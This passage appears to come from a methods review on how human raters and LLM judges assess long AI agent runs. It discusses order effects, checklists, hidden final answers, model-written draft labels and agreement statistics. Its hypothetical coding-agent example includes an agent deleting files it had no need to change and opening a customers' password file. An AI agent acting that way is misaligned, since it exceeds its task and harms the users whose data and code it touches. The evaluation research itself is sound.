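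Pass-or-fail verdicts may leave little room for an order effect. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents. They could watch a video of the run, inspect single steps and fill in a structured form, and pairs of raters agreed on 88.4 per cent of verdicts. Four language models that saw only the final screenshot matched between 80.5 and 85.5 per cent of the students' verdicts. Showing the models 48 screenshots from the whole run added only 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

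The last screen alone predicts most human verdicts. The students may still have considered the early steps, because the final state is often the right basis for a pass-or-fail verdict. Ratings of efficiency or care are therefore a better place to look for order effects.

### Random order and hidden answers

Randomising the order in which raters see competing runs is now common, but it addresses only display order. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 600 runs by agents that inspect images, three for each of 200 tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), experts compared pairs of evaluation plans and programs in random order, with system names hidden.

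Chen and colleagues took another precaution that does bear on step order. Their raters judged how an agent had worked before they saw its final answer. The agents stored notes about images that would later disappear from view. Raters saw the task, the images and the record of stored and retrieved notes, then answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does every note match its image?
- Does every note name its source?
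- Were the notes the agent retrieved enough to determine the answer?

Kappa was 0.74, 0.72 and 0.67 respectively.

A rater who hasn't seen a run's final answer can't excuse careless notes because the answer was right, or look for faults because it was wrong. Hiding the answer also removes what is probably the most memorable item at the end of the run, but the last few steps before it remain visible and could still get too much weight. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the answer first, so they could not measure the effect of hiding it. Their runs were also short, at around 15 actions each.

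Huang and colleagues' tool keeps the agent's final answer on screen while the rater scrolls through the steps. This is convenient for tracing a wrong answer back to its cause, but it also means the rater reads every step in light of the final answer.

In the coding example, the developer could hide the final test results and the agent's closing message while raters answer questions about the agent's conduct. The form would then lock those answers, reveal the results and ask about the outcome. Raters could say that the agent rewrote code unnecessarily in the run that ended badly, but they couldn't say how much harm this did until they saw the broken tests. The method doesn't help raters find where a failure began, because they have to know what failed before they can trace it back.

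A researcher could test the method on pairs of runs with identical early steps but different endings. Raters would judge only the early steps, and half of them would see the ending first. If knowing the ending distorts judgement, the two identical sets of early steps should get more different ratings from the raters who saw the ending than from those who didn't.

### A checklist for one run

Hu and colleagues' protocol is the most complete example of a checklist for long agent runs. Each task has its own list of yes-or-no criteria with weights. Raters read the task, the full record of actions and the screenshots, mark each criterion, and cite the steps that support each answer. A checklist of this kind for the two coding runs might look like this:

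| Stage | Item | Early-break run | Bad-ending run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | The agent read the order page's code. | Pass, step 3 | Pass, step 3 |
| During the work | It left alone every file it had no need to change. | Fail, step 10 | Fail, step 76 |
| During the work | It repaired any damage it caused. | Pass, step 20 | Fail, step 80 |
| Finished shop | The download button works. | Pass, step 79 | Pass, step 75 |
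| Finished shop | All tests pass. | Pass, step 80 | Fail, step 79 |

Hu and colleagues score a run by adding up the weights of the criteria the agent met and dividing by the total weight of all the criteria. With equal weights, the early-break run scores 0.8 and the bad-ending run scores 0.4. Each agent loses one item for the needless change, whether it made the change at step 10 or step 76. The early-break run scores higher because its agent repaired the damage and finished with every test passing, both good reasons to prefer it.

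Citing steps sends raters back to the record and lets a reviewer check an answer without reading all eighty steps. Citations are less useful for showing that a fault didn't happen. No single step proves that an agent left all other files alone, so a rater who skimmed the first twenty steps could miss the deletion and mark the second item as a pass. A list of every file the agent changed, which software can extract from the log, would make mistakes on that item much less likely.

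### Checklists compared with overall ratings

People seem to agree fairly well when they answer specific questions. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), seven people read role-playing conversations and marked 600 checklist items as completed or failed, with a kappa of 0.73. Overall scores can be less reliable. For *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three people rated 20 outputs of AI research systems from 0 to 4 on how faithfully each reconstructed a human reference. The reliability of their average score was 0.72, which implies about 0.46 for a single rater. The two projects used different material and statistics, so comparing them can't show that the checklist caused the better agreement.

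Direct comparisons of the two formats have had mixed results, at least when language models are the raters. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) compared models' ratings of text with and without a checklist. Using a checklist moved the ratings by Gemma-2-27B and a Mistral model closer to human ratings, but moved those by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, further away. Removing items one at a time showed that only some improved the match with human ratings. About 30 per cent of the helpful items covered important criteria that were only implicit.

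Wang and colleagues' phone study compared automated judges of agent runs. One judge broke each task into the conditions that the agent had to meet, then checked the screenshots for each condition. A simpler judge processed screenshots from the whole run and gave one verdict. The simpler judge matched human verdicts more often than the checklist judge with all five language models tested, by 3.0 to 12.7 percentage points. The two judges also differed in which screenshots they processed together, so the checklist may not explain the gap. A third judge answered four fixed questions, including whether the agent had caused side effects or repeated steps without progress. It matched human verdicts more often than the simpler judge with two of the five models and less often with the other three.

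Neither study compared the formats with human raters. People tire and forget in ways that models don't, so a checklist might help them more, though it might also take them longer.

### Missing items, item order and combining the answers

A checklist gives no weight to anything it leaves out. If no item covers private data, an agent's score does not drop when it opens the customers' password file, whether at step 5 or step 75. The usual safeguard is a final question such as "Did you notice any other problem?", but raters answer it from memory and may mention mostly recent events. Asking the question once for each stage of the run would help.

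The choice of items can also create an order effect. Developers can easily think of ten questions about a finished website but only one about how the agent explored the code. If every question has equal weight, the final state counts ten times as much as the exploration. That may be what the developer wants, but it should be chosen deliberately.

Overlapping items have a similar effect. In the example, the bad-ending run fails one item because the agent didn't repair two tests and another because the same two tests fail at the end. Without the repair item, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.50, and the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.25.

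If all the items were shuffled, raters would sometimes judge the outcome first and let that judgment influence their answers about conduct. It is better to shuffle only the conduct questions and always ask about the outcome last. Raters could also answer the questions about each stage as soon as they finish reading it, while its steps are fresh, and return later to items such as the repair.

Giving each item to a different rater would stop answers from influencing each other, but it would take a lot of rater time. Hu and colleagues checked 4,390 items on 245 runs, or about 18 per run. If each item needed its own 30-minute reading of the run, labelling one run would take nine hours of rater time.

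The rule for combining the answers can matter as much as the answers. Hu and colleagues use a weighted score and also a stricter rule, under which a run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. Both coding runs fail under the stricter rule, so it doesn't distinguish the repaired shop from the broken one. It also magnifies small rating errors. If a rater wrongly fails 2 per cent of the items that an agent has met, a flawless run with 18 items has only a 70 per cent chance of passing.

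Hu and colleagues also compared a language-model judge with human judges on those 245 runs, with a similar result. The two agreed on 90.5 per cent of the items and each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of these were the same. Two raters can also agree that a run failed while pointing to different items. The kappa values for Hu and colleagues' human raters cover only the verdict on the whole task, so readers cannot tell from them whether raters agreed on early items as often as on late ones.

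### Summaries written by a language model

Zhang and colleagues gave their raters a summary of each run, written by a language model. They told the model to describe the activity without judging what caused the failure, and they required raters to support their labels with evidence from the original record.

A summary makes early steps easier to find, which could reduce recency effects caused by forgetting. But it is also the first thing a rater learns about the run, so it may create a new primacy effect. If it describes steps 1 to 20 as "explored the project and prepared the files", the rater may never open step 10 and see the deletion, and every other rater who uses that summary is likely to miss it too. Zhang and colleagues' raters disagreed widely even with summaries, but no group worked without them, so the effect of the summaries on the labels is unknown.

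Summaries would be safer if they were built from fixed facts, such as the files the agent changed, the commands that failed and the test results after each change. These facts would lead raters to the important steps without relying on a model to select them.

### Draft labels written by a language model

Raters who are given draft labels start from someone else's answer. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read each run, checked the evidence and settled the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

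The agreement is high for such a difficult task, but both raters started from the same draft. Suppose that two people working alone would choose the same step in 40 per cent of runs. If each instead accepts the draft without question in 70 per cent of runs, and otherwise chooses as before, they will agree in 69 per cent of runs. If the draft is only as good as a person's label, this brings no gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' raters did read the full runs, so they may have been much more critical than this, but we can't tell from the agreement figures alone.

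The drafts could also affect what researchers conclude about agents. In half of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, while outward signs of failure typically appeared only around step 16. If the model tended to pick early steps and raters didn't correct this, errors would seem to start earlier than they did. Zhang and colleagues, whose raters had summaries but no draft labels, provide some independent evidence that errors do start early. In their two sets of coding tasks, errors began on average about a quarter of the way through the run.

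Pisupati and colleagues had raters judge a model's criticisms instead of writing their own. For each step the model had flagged, raters chose between "spot on", "correct location but poor reasoning" and "should not have flagged". The model had seen only the steps up to that point, but the raters could see the whole run, so they could reject a criticism if later steps showed that the flagged step was reasonable. The raters reviewed only runs in which the model had flagged something, and judged only the flagged steps, so the labels omit any fault the model missed. Pisupati and colleagues accept this, and describe their design as favouring the precision of the criticisms over finding every error.

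Comparing their 20 to 30 minutes per run with the two hours doesn't show how much time a draft saves, because the figures come from different tasks. None of these projects timed the same work with and without a draft.

To limit a draft's influence, raters could record their own answer before seeing it, although this gives up most of the work the draft saves. Hiding the draft for only a random sample takes less work. The people who checked *TRACE Bench* did not see the machine's judgements, and their majority still agreed with 93 per cent of them. Huang and colleagues' tool records whether a person or a model produced each answer, so a developer can count how often people change a draft. If they rarely do, the drafts may be good or the raters may be uncritical.

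Giving raters a few deliberately wrong drafts would help separate those explanations. For a run whose error began at step 40, some raters would get a draft that names step 10 and others one that names step 70. The share of wrong drafts that raters accept would measure how readily they defer to the model. If they accept the step-70 drafts more often, they probably also favor late causes over early ones.

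### Why raters can agree and share a bias

High agreement does not show that labels are free from order effects, because raters who read the same steps in the same order can make the same mistake. For example, 100 runs might each contain an equally serious fault, near the start in half of them and near the end in the other half. If each rater independently failed 90 per cent of the late-fault runs and 10 per cent of the early-fault runs, two raters would agree on 82 per cent of all runs, with a kappa of 0.64, despite an extreme recency effect.

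Now suppose the events can be reordered without changing their meaning, and the second rater reads them in reverse. That rater would fail 10 per cent of the runs with the late fault and 90 per cent of the others. Agreement would drop to 18 per cent and kappa to −0.64, even though the average failure rate across the two raters would now be the same for both kinds of run. A developer who chose the protocol with the higher agreement would therefore reject counterbalancing, which lowers agreement by exposing the bias.

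Common forms of quality control have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues accepted unanimous verdicts as final and sent the remaining 282 runs to two senior reviewers. With three raters like those in the example, 73 per cent of verdicts would be unanimous, close to the 75 per cent that Sun and colleagues observed. The raters would unanimously pass about 36 of the 50 runs with an early fault, so no reviewer would look at them. That level of unanimity doesn't rule out bias in Sun and colleagues' labels, though the similar percentages aren't evidence of it either.

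Discussion among raters may not help either. Wang and colleagues' raters settled disagreements through discussion, and Pisupati and colleagues' raters discussed practice runs before starting. Both steps make raters more consistent with each other, including in any habit of forgiving early mistakes.

A practice stage would be a good time to check for that habit. Zhang and colleagues' raters began with 100 calibration runs. A project with a similar stage could add the password-file test there. Each rater would see one copy of the run, with the glance either early or late. The difference between the two groups' average ratings would measure the order effect, whether or not the raters agreed with each other.
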